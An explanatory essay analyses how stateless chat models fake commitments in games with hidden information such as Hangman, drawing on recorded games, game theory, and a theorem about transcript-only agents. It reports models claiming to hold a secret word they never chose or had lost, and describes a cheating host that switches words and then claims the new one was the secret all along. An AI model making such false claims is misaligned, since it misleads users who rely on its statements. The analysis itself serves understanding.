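# Faked commitments by stateless language models in games with hidden information

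## How a chat model carries information from one turn to the next

Many games and deals depend on one party making a private choice and sticking to it. In Hangman, the host picks a word, and the guesser relies on the host to answer every guess from that word. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder sets a price before learning anyone else's, and the seller and rival bidders rely on that price not changing after the envelopes are opened. Someone selling a used car usually has a lowest acceptable price in mind, and the buyer relies on there being one, so that an offer above it should be enough and "I can't go any lower" should be true at some point.

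A chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can take any of these roles. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues list negotiation and tutoring alongside games as tasks in which a hidden fact has to stay the same from turn to turn. A model that hosts Hangman will typically reply that it has thought of a word and print a row of blanks, but there may be no word. If nothing has fixed one, the reply is a faked commitment, a claim to have made a choice when no choice determines the later answers. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what passes from one turn to the next, which for the usual kind of chat model is only text.

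### From the conversation so far to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. When a user sends a message, the software around the model converts the whole conversation, including any developer instructions the user doesn't see, into one sequence of tokens and feeds it to the network. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes what follows as a chain from token history to model state, token scores, token selection, and finally the next token.

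The "state" in this chain is the set of numbers the network computes, layer by layer, as the sequence passes through it. The network's weights are set in training and do not change during a conversation, so the same tokens give the same numbers. Suppose a thousand people open with the same request for a game of Hangman and all get the same reply with six blanks. If the model receives no other text, its state at that moment is the same in all thousand games.

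From the state the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Take three candidate words, "planet", "puzzle" and "jungle", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and pretend that each is a single token and that nothing else is in the running. At temperature 1 a random draw gives "planet" about 67% of the time, "puzzle" 24% and "jungle" 9%. Halve the temperature and "planet" takes 87% of the draws. Double it and "planet" drops to 51%, while "jungle" climbs to 19%. The scores are the same throughout; temperature only changes how often the runners-up win. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, and by convention the software simply takes the token with the top score.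 Then there is no chance involved, and the same text leads to the same reply.

The effect appears when models are told to reveal a secret word. Baldelli and colleagues ran Hangman games at a low temperature of 0.3 and examined the words revealed at the end. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B most often gave "planet", while the smaller GPT-OSS model most often gave "python". Other words also appeared, but the researchers note that with a fixed prompt and no randomness, each model would have given the same word every time.

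The draw happens after the network has finished computing. It produces one token, which is added to the history, and later steps have access to the outcome of the draw only through that token. The cycle repeats with the longer history until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The user's next message adds more tokens, so, as Shkolnikov points out, a question changes the model's state before the model has produced any of its answer. This matters whenever a user asks the model which word it picked.

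### Statelessness and the cache

A model is stateless if each reply depends only on the text sent in the current request. OpenAI describes each text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, does this automatically because, according to its *Prompt caching* guide, the model "doesn't remember anything between requests". A conversation that feels continuous to the user is a series of separate requests, each somewhat longer than the one before.

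Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, so that a developer sends only the new message. OpenAI calls its version stateful, which fairly describes the service, but the model works as before. The server sends the earlier tokens to the model again at every turn, and OpenAI charges for them as input each time.

Developers can write the model's side of the history themselves. Anthropic openly allows requests to include earlier assistant messages that Claude did not write. A developer could type "I have thought of a word" into the assistant's part of the conversation, and the model would continue exactly as if it had produced the line itself, because the text is the same in both cases.

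People who built guessing games on earlier models soon ran into this problem. *The Stateless AI Guessing Game* compares the experience to playing against an amnesiac, because the model could draw only on what the user had typed and what it had itself output. The secret had to be somewhere in that text, so the author had the model write its chosen object into the conversation in a form the player couldn't easily read, such as encoded digits, Hindi or Japanese.

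Servers do keep one thing between turns, the key-value cache, and it is large enough to raise the suspicion that a six-letter secret word could be stored there. For every token, at every layer, the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses again when it processes later tokens. Servers store these lists because recomputing them for the whole conversation at each step would be slow. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache for Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, takes 136 kilobytes per token and passes 100 megabytes over a conversation of twenty turns.

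But for a fixed model, the cache is a deterministic function of the token sequence. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026), which proposes publishing ready-made caches of documents, relies on this property, and *Knowledge Packs* (2026) gives a short proof by induction over the layers. The proof needs causal attention, which chat models generally use and which means that the computation at any position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. It also needs a way of marking positions that depends on the index alone. At the first layer, the numbers for a position depend only on its token and its index. At each higher layer, they depend only on the outputs of the layer below at the same position and earlier ones, and by assumption the tokens up to that point determine those outputs. The tokens up to a position therefore determine its cache entries at every layer, and nothing added to the conversation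 later can alter them.

Qasim and colleagues tested this by having six models from four families generate 30 tokens each, always choosing the top-scoring token, both with the cache and without it, recomputing everything from scratch. Every model produced exactly the same tokens both ways. The models were small, between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, but the argument depends on the network's architecture, not its size. Real servers may add a little numerical noise, since the order in which a chip performs its additions can change the last digits of a result. This noise could change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, but it doesn't store a secret word.

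Commercial services treat the cache as disposable. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* reference for developers promises the same response with or without it. Entries last five minutes after their last use by default, or an hour for a higher price. After that, the next request processes the text again from the beginning. On the company's newest models, prompts of fewer than 512 tokens are never cached, which would cover the first few turns of a Hangman game if the developer had added no long instructions. If a player leaves a longer game for half an hour under the default setting, the server has to rebuild the cache from the conversation, and the game continues. If the secret word had existed only in the cached numbers, it would have been lost during the break.

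The cache therefore cannot store a choice separately from the text, though the numbers that the network computes from the text might already make one particular word more likely.

### Reasoning text

Many current models work through a request in writing before they reply. This reasoning text consists of ordinary tokens. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide explains that these tokens take up room in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one request, and that customers pay for them as output. The interface doesn't show the raw reasoning text, and developers get at most a summary.

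While the model is producing a reply, its reasoning text is part of the token history. If the model chooses "planet" in its reasoning, the network computes every later token of that turn with "planet" in its input. The model can therefore pick a word and print the right number of blanks for it within a single turn, without the user seeing the word.

When the application sends the next message to the model, it may include the reasoning text from the previous turn or send only what the user saw. This determines whether a private choice carries over. If the application keeps the reasoning, the model receives the chosen word, "planet", along with the transcript, the conversation that both sides can see. The model is still stateless, but it receives more text than the user does. If the application drops the reasoning, the next turn starts from the transcript alone, which doesn't contain "planet".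 The cache doesn't preserve the word either. When Anthropic's interface drops a block of reasoning, the stored entries no longer match from that point onward, and the server has to recompute the rest. Whether the reasoning is kept varies, even between models from the same company.

### Regenerating and branching

Since a reply depends only on the text, anyone who has the text can restart the conversation from an earlier point. Chat applications commonly have a button that discards the last reply and generates a new one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's /rewind command cuts the conversation back to an earlier turn. Developers using OpenAI's interface can start a new line of conversation from an earlier response. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) calls such models "multiverse generators" for this reason.

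Each continuation from a shared starting point is a branch. All branches start with the same token history and therefore the same model state. They diverge either because the user asks something different on each one or, at temperatures above 0, because sampling picks different tokens. No branch contains any trace of the others, so a model that has just named its word on one branch works on the next from a text in which the user has not yet asked for it.

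A researcher can easily ask a chat model for the secret word, return to the same point in the game, and ask again to see whether the answer is the same. This is impossible with a human opponent, who would remember the first question. A person who had written the word down would give the same answer each time anyway, but a model's answer is less predictable. Baldelli and colleagues copied games of Hangman after four turns, then asked for the word in one copy and asked in the others whether it was a particular candidate.

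### A game of Hangman, turn by turn

The same researchers recorded a short game with Gemini 3 through Google's public chat interface in November 2025. The interface displayed a summary of the model's reasoning text, so that reasoning can be compared with the text available to the model one turn later.

In the first turn, the model can read the user's request to host a game of Hangman, think of a secret word without revealing it, and print the blanks. According to the reasoning summary, the model chooses GALAXY. The word is then in the token history for the rest of that turn. In its visible reply, the model says it has a word in mind and shows six blanks.

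The user then asks whether there is an "A". The model can now read only the request, its own announcement, the six blanks and the new question. It can't read GALAXY because, according to Baldelli and colleagues, the interface discards reasoning text between turns. The new reasoning summary gives the secret word as JUNGLE, which also has six letters, and includes a resolution not to change it. The model replies that there is no "A", although GALAXY has two.

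At the third turn, the user pauses the game and asks whether the word is written down anywhere in the conversation. The model can read everything on the screen, including the announcement that a word had been chosen and the answer about the letter "A", but it can't read GALAXY or JUNGLE, which never appeared there. It replies that the word is not written anywhere and offers to continue by committing to a word that fits the board, such as RHYTHM or SYSTEM.

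## When a secret choice exists and when it is only claimed

Gemini 3 said it had a word in mind, but two turns later it offered to commit to one, which the user had reason to think it had already done. A host of Hangman makes a private commitment when it chooses a word before the questions begin, the other player can learn the word only through the game, and the word determines every answer. If the host denies the letter "A", it is because the word has no "A".

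Baldelli and colleagues write the rules of such games in a form that helps to separate commitment from consistency, which is weaker. The host picks a secret $s$ from a set of candidates, such as the words in a dictionary. Each reply must then equal $R(s, H, x)$, where $x$ is the latest question, $H$ is the transcript so far, and $R$ is the rule of the game. In Hangman, $R$ gives the positions of the guessed letter in the secret word. They call a host consistent if some fixed $s$ makes every reply correct.

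If we apply that definition to one finished game, a host who never chose anything can pass it. As long as the dictionary contains a word that fits all the answers, anyone can look for it afterwards and call it the secret. To rule this out, we have to consider the questions that the guesser didn't ask. Let $q$ be any series of questions the guesser might put, and let $a_t(q)$ be the host's answer to the question at turn $t$. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the two properties are

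$$\text{consistent:}\quad \forall q\ \ \exists s\ \ \forall t:\ \ a_t(q) = R(s, H_{t-1}, q_t)$$

$$\text{committed:}\quad \exists s\ \ \forall q\ \ \forall t:\ \ a_t(q) = R(s, H_{t-1}, q_t)$$

The definitions of a consistent host and a committed host differ only in the order of their first two quantifiers. A consistent host ends up with some word whatever the guesser asks, but different questions may lead to different words. A committed host has one word that would decide its answers to any questions. The counterfactual test for commitment is whether the same word would have decided the replies if the guesser had asked something else.

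Stanford's *Assignment 1* (2014), a programming course handout, gives an example in which the board shows D O – B L E, the guesser has one guess left, and only "doable" and "double" fit. The guesser has an even chance against a fair host. A host who has committed to neither word can reject an "A" and reveal "double", or reject a "U" and reveal "doable". Either game looks fair by itself, but no single secret word would make both rejections correct.

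An uncommitted host isn't necessarily a worse opponent. Suppose this one tosses a coin at the last guess and accepts the letter if it lands heads. The guesser then wins half the time, just as often as against a fair host who picked one of the two words at random, and transcripts of many such games would look the same for both hosts. But the guesser has to trust the host to toss the coin fairly and accept the result, whereas a word fixed in advance would have determined whether the guess was right.

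### Five ways to say that there is no "A"

Suppose a guesser sees six blanks, asks for an "A", and hears that there isn't one. At least five different things could have happened on the host's side.

The host may have written JUNGLE on a slip of paper before the game and looked at the slip. This is a kept choice, and it meets all three conditions. A model can do the same if the software around it stores notes that the guesser doesn't see. In one game that Baldelli and colleagues ran this way, GPT-OSS 120B's notes contained the word "planet", the guesses so far ("D", "A" and "T"), and the positions of "A" and "T" in the word. Whichever letter the guesser tried next, the model would have had "planet" in its input when it answered.

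The host may instead have chosen GALAXY, lost it, and picked JUNGLE when asked. This happened in the Gemini game, although the first reasoning summary mentions keeping track of the word internally. By the third turn, the summary listed SYSTEM, NUMBER and EXPERT as words that would still fit.

The transcript shows none of this. A host with JUNGLE written on a slip of paper would have produced the same six blanks and the same missing "A". Without the summaries, even someone who knew about GALAXY might have attributed the wrong answer to a spelling mistake by a model that still had the word. This is a single game, and a summary only condenses the reasoning text, but it is hard to see how condensing could turn one word into the other.

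A lost choice breaks the third condition because the value no longer determines the answers. Gemini's announcement is a slightly odd case of a faked commitment. The model had chosen a word moments earlier, so "I have a word in mind" was accurate about what had just happened. But the guesser relies on that statement for later answers, and the interface was about to discard the only text that contained the word.

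A third kind of host never chooses a word and says "no" because plenty of six-letter words have no "A". This breaks the first condition and therefore the third, since no chosen word governs the answers, so the announcement is again a faked commitment. On the same day in November 2025, the researchers played the same opening with two other chat services. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, announced a five-letter word and said it had no "A". Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a seven-letter word and said it had one. According to Baldelli and colleagues, GPT-5.1 wrote no reasoning text for a request of this kind, so it had nowhere to write down a word before replying. Claude did reason, but where the user couldn't see it, so it may have chosen a word and lost it, or never chosen one.

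A host might use PYTHON in every game. If the host checks each guess against it, this choice meets the first and third conditions, because the word was fixed before the game began and would have determined the answer to any question. But it is poorly concealed, since anyone who has played this host before, or can run the same model, may know the word before the first guess. I would not call this a faked commitment, because the word exists and determines the host's answers.

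Models often strongly favour particular secrets. When told to reveal their Hangman word, Alibaba's two Qwen3 models in the study leaned towards "elephant" and "apple". In a second exercise, the model played a patient with a hidden illness while a trainee doctor asked yes-or-no questions about symptoms. Although the prompt specified a "random, realistic, but non-obvious" condition, GPT-OSS 120B and the larger Qwen3 model both favoured sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, and the smaller Qwen3 model often gave Cushing's syndrome. A trainee who practised with the same model a few times would learn what to guess.

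However, models gave these words when asked to reveal a secret, and a word revealed at the end need not have determined the earlier answers. Before any letters are guessed, a model may be most likely to reveal "planet", yet still answer that the word has no "A". "Planet" no longer fits after that answer, so the model will probably reveal another word. A preference for a word is a commitment only if that word would have determined every answer.

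Finally, the host may have had PLANET in mind, heard the guess, and switched to PYTHON so that the guesser would lose a life. Switching breaks the third condition, as losing the choice does. But the opening announcement wasn't faked, because the host had a word and could have kept to it. The host fakes a commitment at the end, by claiming that PYTHON was the word all along. Gemini could not have cheated this way on its second turn, because it no longer had GALAXY to abandon.

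### Twenty questions without an object

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrate the host who never chooses with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. They argue that a model told to think of an object will not pick one and stick to it, but will produce each answer on the fly to fit the earlier ones. At any point, several objects may fit all the answers so far, and they describe this set of objects as existing "in superposition", a term from quantum physics for a system that is in several states at once. Each new answer removes some objects from the set.

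Any user who can regenerate replies can test whether the model had chosen an object. The guesser gives up and asks for the object, and the model names one that fits its earlier answers. When the guesser regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. The paper presents this as a consequence of how models produce text and doesn't report how often it happens. It also notes in passing that the problem is easy to fix, for instance by having the model record the object in a hidden monologue.

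The paper takes no position on whether the model stores a list of candidates, though the term "superposition" might suggest that it does. An observer can work out the set of fitting objects from the transcript, whether or not anything in the network corresponds to it.

Shanahan and his co-authors use the game to illustrate a larger claim about the characters that models play. On their account, a model keeps open a range of characters that fit what has been said, rather than settling on one at the start, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. They credit this picture, and the term "simulacra" for the characters, to *Simulators*, an essay that a writer using the name Janus posted on LessWrong in September 2022. Their paper is mainly about models that have had no further training after learning to predict text, and they say it is unclear how well the picture applies to models that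 have. Commercial chat models have all had further training, so the game is worth trying on one.

*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) describes a classroom guessing game with ten questions, played with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instructions tell the model that it is thinking of an object, but neither they nor the software specify one. In the reported game, the player learned that the object was man-made and relatively small, and eventually arrived at a lamp. The player then returned to the question about size and asked it 16 times with the same history. The model answered "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. The player continued from one of the "no" answers and learned that the object was not fixed in place, transported people and had four wheels, which led to a car instead of a lamp.

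The 14 to 2 split would not prove much by itself, because "relatively small" is vague and a person thinking of one definite object might waver over it too. The two endings are better evidence, since no object fits both games. Still, people find the idea of a hidden object hard to give up. Teachers who had just watched the game branch this way often asked how the model decides which object to pick at the beginning.

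Regenerating a reply can reveal that a model hasn't committed to an object, but it can't confirm that the model has. A model with a strong favourite, or one running at temperature 0, may name the same object every time it is asked from the same point. It might still have named another if the guesser's earlier questions had been different, so the counterfactual test requires going back and changing those questions.

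### People and programs that do the same

People have deliberately played twenty questions without choosing an object. In *Law Without Law*, the physicist John Archibald Wheeler (1983) describes a party at which one guest leaves the room, supposedly so that the others can agree on a word. When the guest returns and starts asking questions, the first answers come quickly, but each one takes longer than the last. The guest finally asks whether the word is "cloud". Someone says yes, and everyone laughs.

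The others had agreed not to choose a word. Each could give any answer, as long as they had in mind a word that fitted it and all the earlier answers. Wheeler used the game to illustrate quantum physics, in which the choice of measurement helps determine what the experimenter finds. As one of the parallels, he noted that the game would have ended with a different word if the guest had asked different questions, which is the same idea as the counterfactual test.

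The party closely matches Gemini's game because in both, each answer was based on a definite word, but the answers didn't all share the same one. The fifth person to answer has heard the first four replies but doesn't know which words they were based on, so they have to think of a new one. Gemini was in the same position when it came up with JUNGLE.

The rule about having a word in mind also explains why the answers slowed down. Without the rule, people could say yes or no as they liked, and each reply might sound reasonable even if no word fitted all of them. Under the rule, a player who postpones the choice has to keep checking that at least one word still fits.

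A computer can do this checking quickly, and Stanford University students have been writing a program that does, in an exercise known as Evil Hangman. Stanford's *Assignment 0* (2008) describes a Hangman host that never chooses a word and instead keeps a list of every word that could still fit. Keith Schwarz's *Evil Hangman*, written for teachers who might want to set the exercise, explains that an ordinary Hangman program picks one word and reports on it accurately. The Evil Hangman program keeps shortening its list in whatever way best avoids the player's guesses.

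The 2014 handout gives an example in which English has only nine four-letter words: ALLY, BETA, COOL, DEAL, ELSE, FLEW, GOOD, HOPE and IBEX. The player guesses "E". The program groups the words by where "E" appears in them and keeps the largest group. The largest group is ALLY, COOL and GOOD, which have no "E", so the program reports a wrong guess. The player then guesses "O". COOL and GOOD both have "O" as their second and third letters, so they form a larger group than ALLY, and the program reveals two "O"s.

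If the player had guessed the same letters in the opposite order, the program would have reported no "O", because six of the nine words have no "O" and they form the largest family. That would have eliminated COOL and GOOD. At the next guess, "E", the program would have revealed an "E", because the families with one "E" have two words each and the family with no "E" contains only ALLY. The final word would then have an "E" and no "O", instead of two "O"s and no "E". The program follows a fixed rule without randomness and never contradicts itself within a game, yet it has no secret word. For the same reason, running a language model at temperature 0 doesn't commit it to a secret choice.

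When the player runs out of guesses, the program shows one of the remaining words as the one it "chose". Stanford tells students that the player will have no way of knowing the word wasn't chosen beforehand, although a delay of three seconds or more after each guess would probably arouse suspicion.

Evil Hangman also needs no private memory. Its list always contains exactly the dictionary words that fit the board and the wrong guesses, both of which are on the screen. The program could delete the list after every turn and rebuild it from the screen without changing the game. A host who lost the slip of paper with JUNGLE on it could not recover the word that way, because many other words would fit the same board.

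## What a player who remembers only the transcript can keep secret

Baldelli and colleagues prove a theorem about chat models that, like the host who lost the slip of paper, have only the transcript to work from. Roughly, such a model cannot base all its answers on a secret that the transcript leaves undetermined. The idea behind the proof is sound, but the theorem as stated has counterexamples, which help show what a stateless model can do without private memory.

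### The definitions and the theorem

The theorem is about public-only chat agents. An agent of this kind draws each reply from probabilities that depend only on the transcript and the user's latest message:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $H_{t-1}$ is the transcript before turn $t$, $x_t$ is the new message, $y_t$ is the reply, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. A stateless model fits this description if the application discards its reasoning text after each turn and supplies no hidden notes. The model may still reason at length within a turn, since that reasoning only affects which reply it gives.

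The agent has to carry out a private state interactive task, which generalizes the rules of Hangman. Before the first turn, it privately picks a secret $s$ from a set $D$. Every reply must then equal $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $R$ is deterministic.

Baldelli and colleagues then define two properties. Hidden-state consistency is the familiar requirement that some fixed $s$ in $D$ makes every reply correct. Public underdetermination means that some member of $D$ other than $s$ still fits the transcript at every round until the rules of the task narrow the secret down to one value. A Hangman host has this property if it doesn't reveal the word before the guessed letters determine it.

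According to the theorem, no public-only chat agent can guarantee both properties in a private state interactive task. An accompanying lemma adds the obvious condition that $D$ has at least two members.

### The proof, step by step

The proof takes any public-only agent and a user whose questions leave at least two candidates until the final reveal. Let $C_{t-1}$ be the set of candidates that fit the transcript before turn $t$. On the Hangman board D O – B L E, for example, this set contains "doable" and "double".

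Since $C_{t-1}$ has at least two members, the proof continues, there must be a question $x_t$ and two candidates $s$ and $s'$ for which the rules require different answers:

$$R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t) \neq R(s', H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

On the example board, the letter "A" is such a question. In Hangman this step always works, because two words that fit the same board must differ in a letter that the guesser hasn't tried. Other tasks need an extra assumption. In the simulated-patient exercise, two illnesses might call for the same answer to every question about symptoms, so that only a direct question about the diagnosis would separate them.

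Suppose the guesser asks for the letter "A". A consistent host must accept it if the secret is "doable" and reject it if the secret is "double". But the transcript is the same in both cases, and the host's probabilities depend only on the transcript and the question. The probability of accepting would therefore have to be both one and zero, which is impossible. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the host would then be wrong half the time whichever word was the secret.

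The proof concludes that a consistent agent would have to put information about the secret into the transcript, which would violate public underdetermination.

### Hosts that the proof misses

The argument compares two games with the same transcript and different secrets, but the definitions don't guarantee that such a pair exists.

A host that uses "planet" in every game needs only the transcript from earlier turns, and all its replies are correct for one fixed word. If the guesser has tried "D" and "A" and sees an "A" in third place, "quartz" and many other words still fit. This host therefore has both properties in every game. The proof doesn't apply to it because it never plays a game with the same transcript in which the secret is "quartz".

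A host can easily vary its word, which answers the objection that a host that always uses the same word isn't choosing. It could count the characters in the user's opening message and take the word at that position in a long list. Different users would get different words, and the host could recompute the word at every turn because the opening message stays in the transcript. A guesser who doesn't know the rule couldn't tell this host from any other, but one who knows it could work out the word before the first guess.

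Evil Hangman is another counterexample if hidden-state consistency applies only to one finished game, but not if the same word must determine the answers to every possible series of guesses.

The theorem can be repaired by saying whom the secret is hidden from. Let $S$ be a secret that the host drew at random before the first question, and suppose the draw left no trace in the transcript. Someone who knows how the host picks its secrets, and who has read the transcript, can still only give each candidate a probability. The same goes for a public-only agent that has to produce the next reply. Whatever its policy, its chance of answering correctly is limited by

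$$\Pr\big(y_t = R(S, H_{t-1}, x_t)\big) \;\le\; \max_{y}\ \Pr\big(R(S, H_{t-1}, x_t) = y\big)$$

with both probabilities taken given the transcript and the question. The agent's reply has no connection with $S$ except through the transcript, so it can't do better than the likeliest answer. If "doable" and "double" are equally likely, the agent is right half the time at best. If the host picks "doable" in 90% of the games that reach this board, the agent can be right 90% of the time. It can be certain of being right only when every candidate that is still possible requires the same answer.

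A public-only agent can't reliably stick to a secret if an observer who knew its habits and had read the transcript would still be uncertain about it. Gemini's secret word, GALAXY, existed for one turn, and on the next turn the model could at best have guessed it.

The repair assumes that the agent makes new random draws at each turn and discards the old ones. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) models players as programs that keep a record of every random bit they have used. Such a program can reconstruct a secret key from the first round by rerunning its earlier computation. A chat service could recover GALAXY in a similar way if it stored the random numbers behind the first reply and repeated the turn, but those numbers would then be a private memory in a less readable form.

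### Secrets written in code

In an earlier abstract of the Hangman paper, Baldelli and colleagues wrote that public-only agents cannot combine "secrecy and consistency". In the current version, they write that such agents cannot both keep the secret unresolved in the transcript and stay consistent with the secret. The new wording is more careful because the transcript can contain a secret that the user cannot read.

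A model can write its secret word into the conversation as a string of digits or in Japanese, as in the stateless guessing game. The transcript then determines the word, so there is no longer public underdetermination, and the theorem still holds. The player still doesn't know the word, because the theorem is about what the transcript determines, and a player may not be able to work all of that out.

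Halpern and colleagues analyse a game in which this difference is essential. One player secretly seals one of two options in an envelope, and the other player then names an option. The first player then either opens the envelope or destroys it, and wins only by opening it to show the option the opponent didn't name. Without an envelope, the players can use a commitment scheme, in which the first player sends a string computed from the chosen option and some random bits. The string corresponds to only one option, so an opponent with unlimited computing power could always work out which, but an opponent with realistic limits would find it practically impossible to tell strings for the two options apart.

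The player who sends a commitment string keeps a key for opening it later. A public-only agent has no private place to keep a new key, so at its next turn it has to decode the string using only its policy and the transcript. If a player with access to the same model can't decode the string, the agent can't either. Simple codes work against people because a model reads encoded digits more easily than most people do, but they fail if the player pastes the digits into another chat window and asks what they mean.

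A developer could get around this by putting a permanent key in the instructions the user doesn't see. With an encryption tool, the model could then pick a different word in each game, encrypt it, write the result into the transcript and decrypt it at every turn. It would still need no memory of the individual game, but all its secrets would depend on the user never seeing those instructions.

### Choosing one answer at a time

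A host can also play without a secret and choose each answer when the question comes. If it chooses with the right probabilities, the guesser can't tell from the conversation. Readers can check this by hand with a small example that isn't from any of these papers.

The host thinks of a number from 1 to 4, and the guesser asks "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on until the host says yes. A committed host draws the number at the start, with probability 1/4 for each. A postponing host chooses each answer only when asked. It says yes to "Is it 1?" with probability 1/4. If it says no, three numbers are left, so it says yes to "Is it 2?" with probability 1/3. If the guesser gets to "Is it 3?", the probability is 1/2, and if the guesser gets to "Is it 4?", the host always says yes.

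| Answers | Committed host | Postponing host |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| no, yes | 1/4 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 |
| no, no, yes | 1/4 | 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| no, no, no, yes | 1/4 | 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4 |

The two columns agree because of the chain rule of probability, which breaks up the probability of a series of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ into steps:

$$\Pr(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \Pr(a_1)\,\Pr(a_2 \mid a_1) \cdots \Pr(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

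At each step, the postponing host gives each answer with the probability that a committed host would give it after the same earlier answers. If the game opens with "Is it even?", the postponing host says yes with probability 1/2, because two of the four numbers are even. It needs only the list of numbers that are still possible, which it can get from the transcript. Multiplying the probabilities from each step shows that any sequence of answers is equally likely with either host, even if the guesser changes the order of the questions or makes them up during the game. Playing again doesn't help the guesser tell the hosts apart, since each new game is a new draw for both.

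Computer scientists use the same equivalence, which they call the principle of deferred decisions, to analyse programs that make random choices. They treat each choice as made when the program reveals it, rather than in advance. The encyclopedia entry *Principle of deferred decision* gives the example of clock solitaire, where one can find the chance of winning by treating each card's value as chosen when the player turns it over.

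Branches make the difference visible. Suppose the guesser asks "Is it 1?", returns to the start of the game, asks "Is it 2?", and continues in this way until each of the four questions has its own branch. A committed host says yes on one branch and no on the other three, every time. For the postponing host, each question is the opening question of its branch, so it says yes with probability 1/4 on each, whatever it says on the others. Its results over the four branches are:

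- exactly one yes: $4 \times \tfrac14 \times (\tfrac34)^3 = \tfrac{27}{64}$, about 42%
- no yes at all: $(\tfrac34)^4 = \tfrac{81}{256}$, about 32%
- two or more: $1 - \tfrac{108}{256} - \tfrac{81}{256} = \tfrac{67}{256}$, about 26%

The postponing host therefore denies every number or accepts several in more than half of all cases. It still averages one yes per set of four branches, the same as the committed host, so an experimenter has to look at each set separately. A single set may well contain exactly one yes by luck, but ten sets from ten games would all do so only about once in 5,600 attempts. With a thousand numbers and a thousand branches, the probabilities change little, to about 37% for no yes, 37% for exactly one and 26% for several.

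### Mixed strategies, behaviour strategies and forgetting

Kuhn's theorem gives conditions under which a player can replace an early random choice with later ones. *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) compares the two ways of playing at random. A player with a mixed strategy randomly draws a complete plan before the game starts and then follows it, while a player with a behaviour strategy makes a separate random choice at each decision. In the number game, the committed host has a mixed strategy over four plans, such as "answer as if the number is 3", and the postponing host has a behaviour strategy.

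Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, meaning one that leads to each outcome with the same probability. A player has perfect recall if, at every decision, they still know everything they knew at their earlier decisions and what they chose. Kuhn also proved the converse, that a player must have perfect recall if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy (Foo and Schipper, 2025, *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*).

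The proof in the lecture *Games with Missing Information* (Strass, 2026) builds the behaviour strategy by division. The probability of a move is the probability that the random plan includes that move and all the player's moves leading up to it, divided by the probability that it includes the moves leading up to it. In the number game, a random plan says no to 1 with probability 3/4 and no to both 1 and 2 with probability 2/4, so the second no gets a probability of 2/4 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. Multiplying these fractions along a game cancels each denominator with the numerator before it, leaving the probability that the original random plan gives to the player's moves in that game.

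Whether a public-only host has perfect recall depends on what counts as a move. If its moves are just its public answers, the transcript lists them all, and Kuhn's theorem guarantees that postponing works. But suppose the host also has to write its number on a slip of paper, which the players will open at the end, and can't look at the slip again. The host has then forgotten one of its moves, so the theorem no longer guarantees that postponing works.

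Endriss (2024), in *Game Theory 2024*, has a one-player game that reduces this to its essentials. Ann chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and chooses again. She wins if the two choices are the same. A mixed strategy that gives "left both times" and "right both times" a probability of 1/2 each always wins. With a behaviour strategy, Ann goes left with probability $p$ the first time and $q$ the second time, and wins with probability

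$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

This is less than 1 unless $p$ and $q$ are both 0 or both 1. If she tosses a fair coin each time, she wins half her games. If she goes left 90% of the time, she wins 82%, but anyone who bets that her first choice will be left will be right 90% of the time. If she always goes left, she always wins, but everybody knows what she will do. The host that always uses "planet" is likewise consistent but predictable.

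To follow the mixed strategy, Ann would have to know at her second choice which of the two plans she had drawn, so she would also know her first choice, which she is supposed to have forgotten. Kaneko and Kline (1995), in *Behavior Strategies, Mixed Strategies and Perfect Recall*, show that a mixed strategy can carry more information than the description of the game gives the player. This extra information makes up completely for the forgetting under a condition they call A-loss, which holds roughly when everything the player has forgotten comes down to their own earlier actions. A host that has lost its secret word meets this condition, so remembering the plan it drew would make up fully for the loss. In practice, though, the plan has to be stored somewhere, and the host can't store it in the transcript without showing it to the other player.

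According to *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, by Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, Kuhn's paper also treats a forgetful player as a team, in which a separate agent makes each decision on the player's behalf. Endriss suggests a practical version, with different agents playing for you in different rounds and little communication between them. Wheeler's party guests were literally such a team. The comparison is nearly as close for a stateless model, because the team members can communicate only through the transcript, and the opponent reads all of it.

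### When the difference matters

If a person plays the number game for fun, it doesn't matter whether the host commits to a number or postpones the choice, as long as the host gets the probabilities right. It matters when the choice has to agree with something outside the conversation or be independent of what the other player does.

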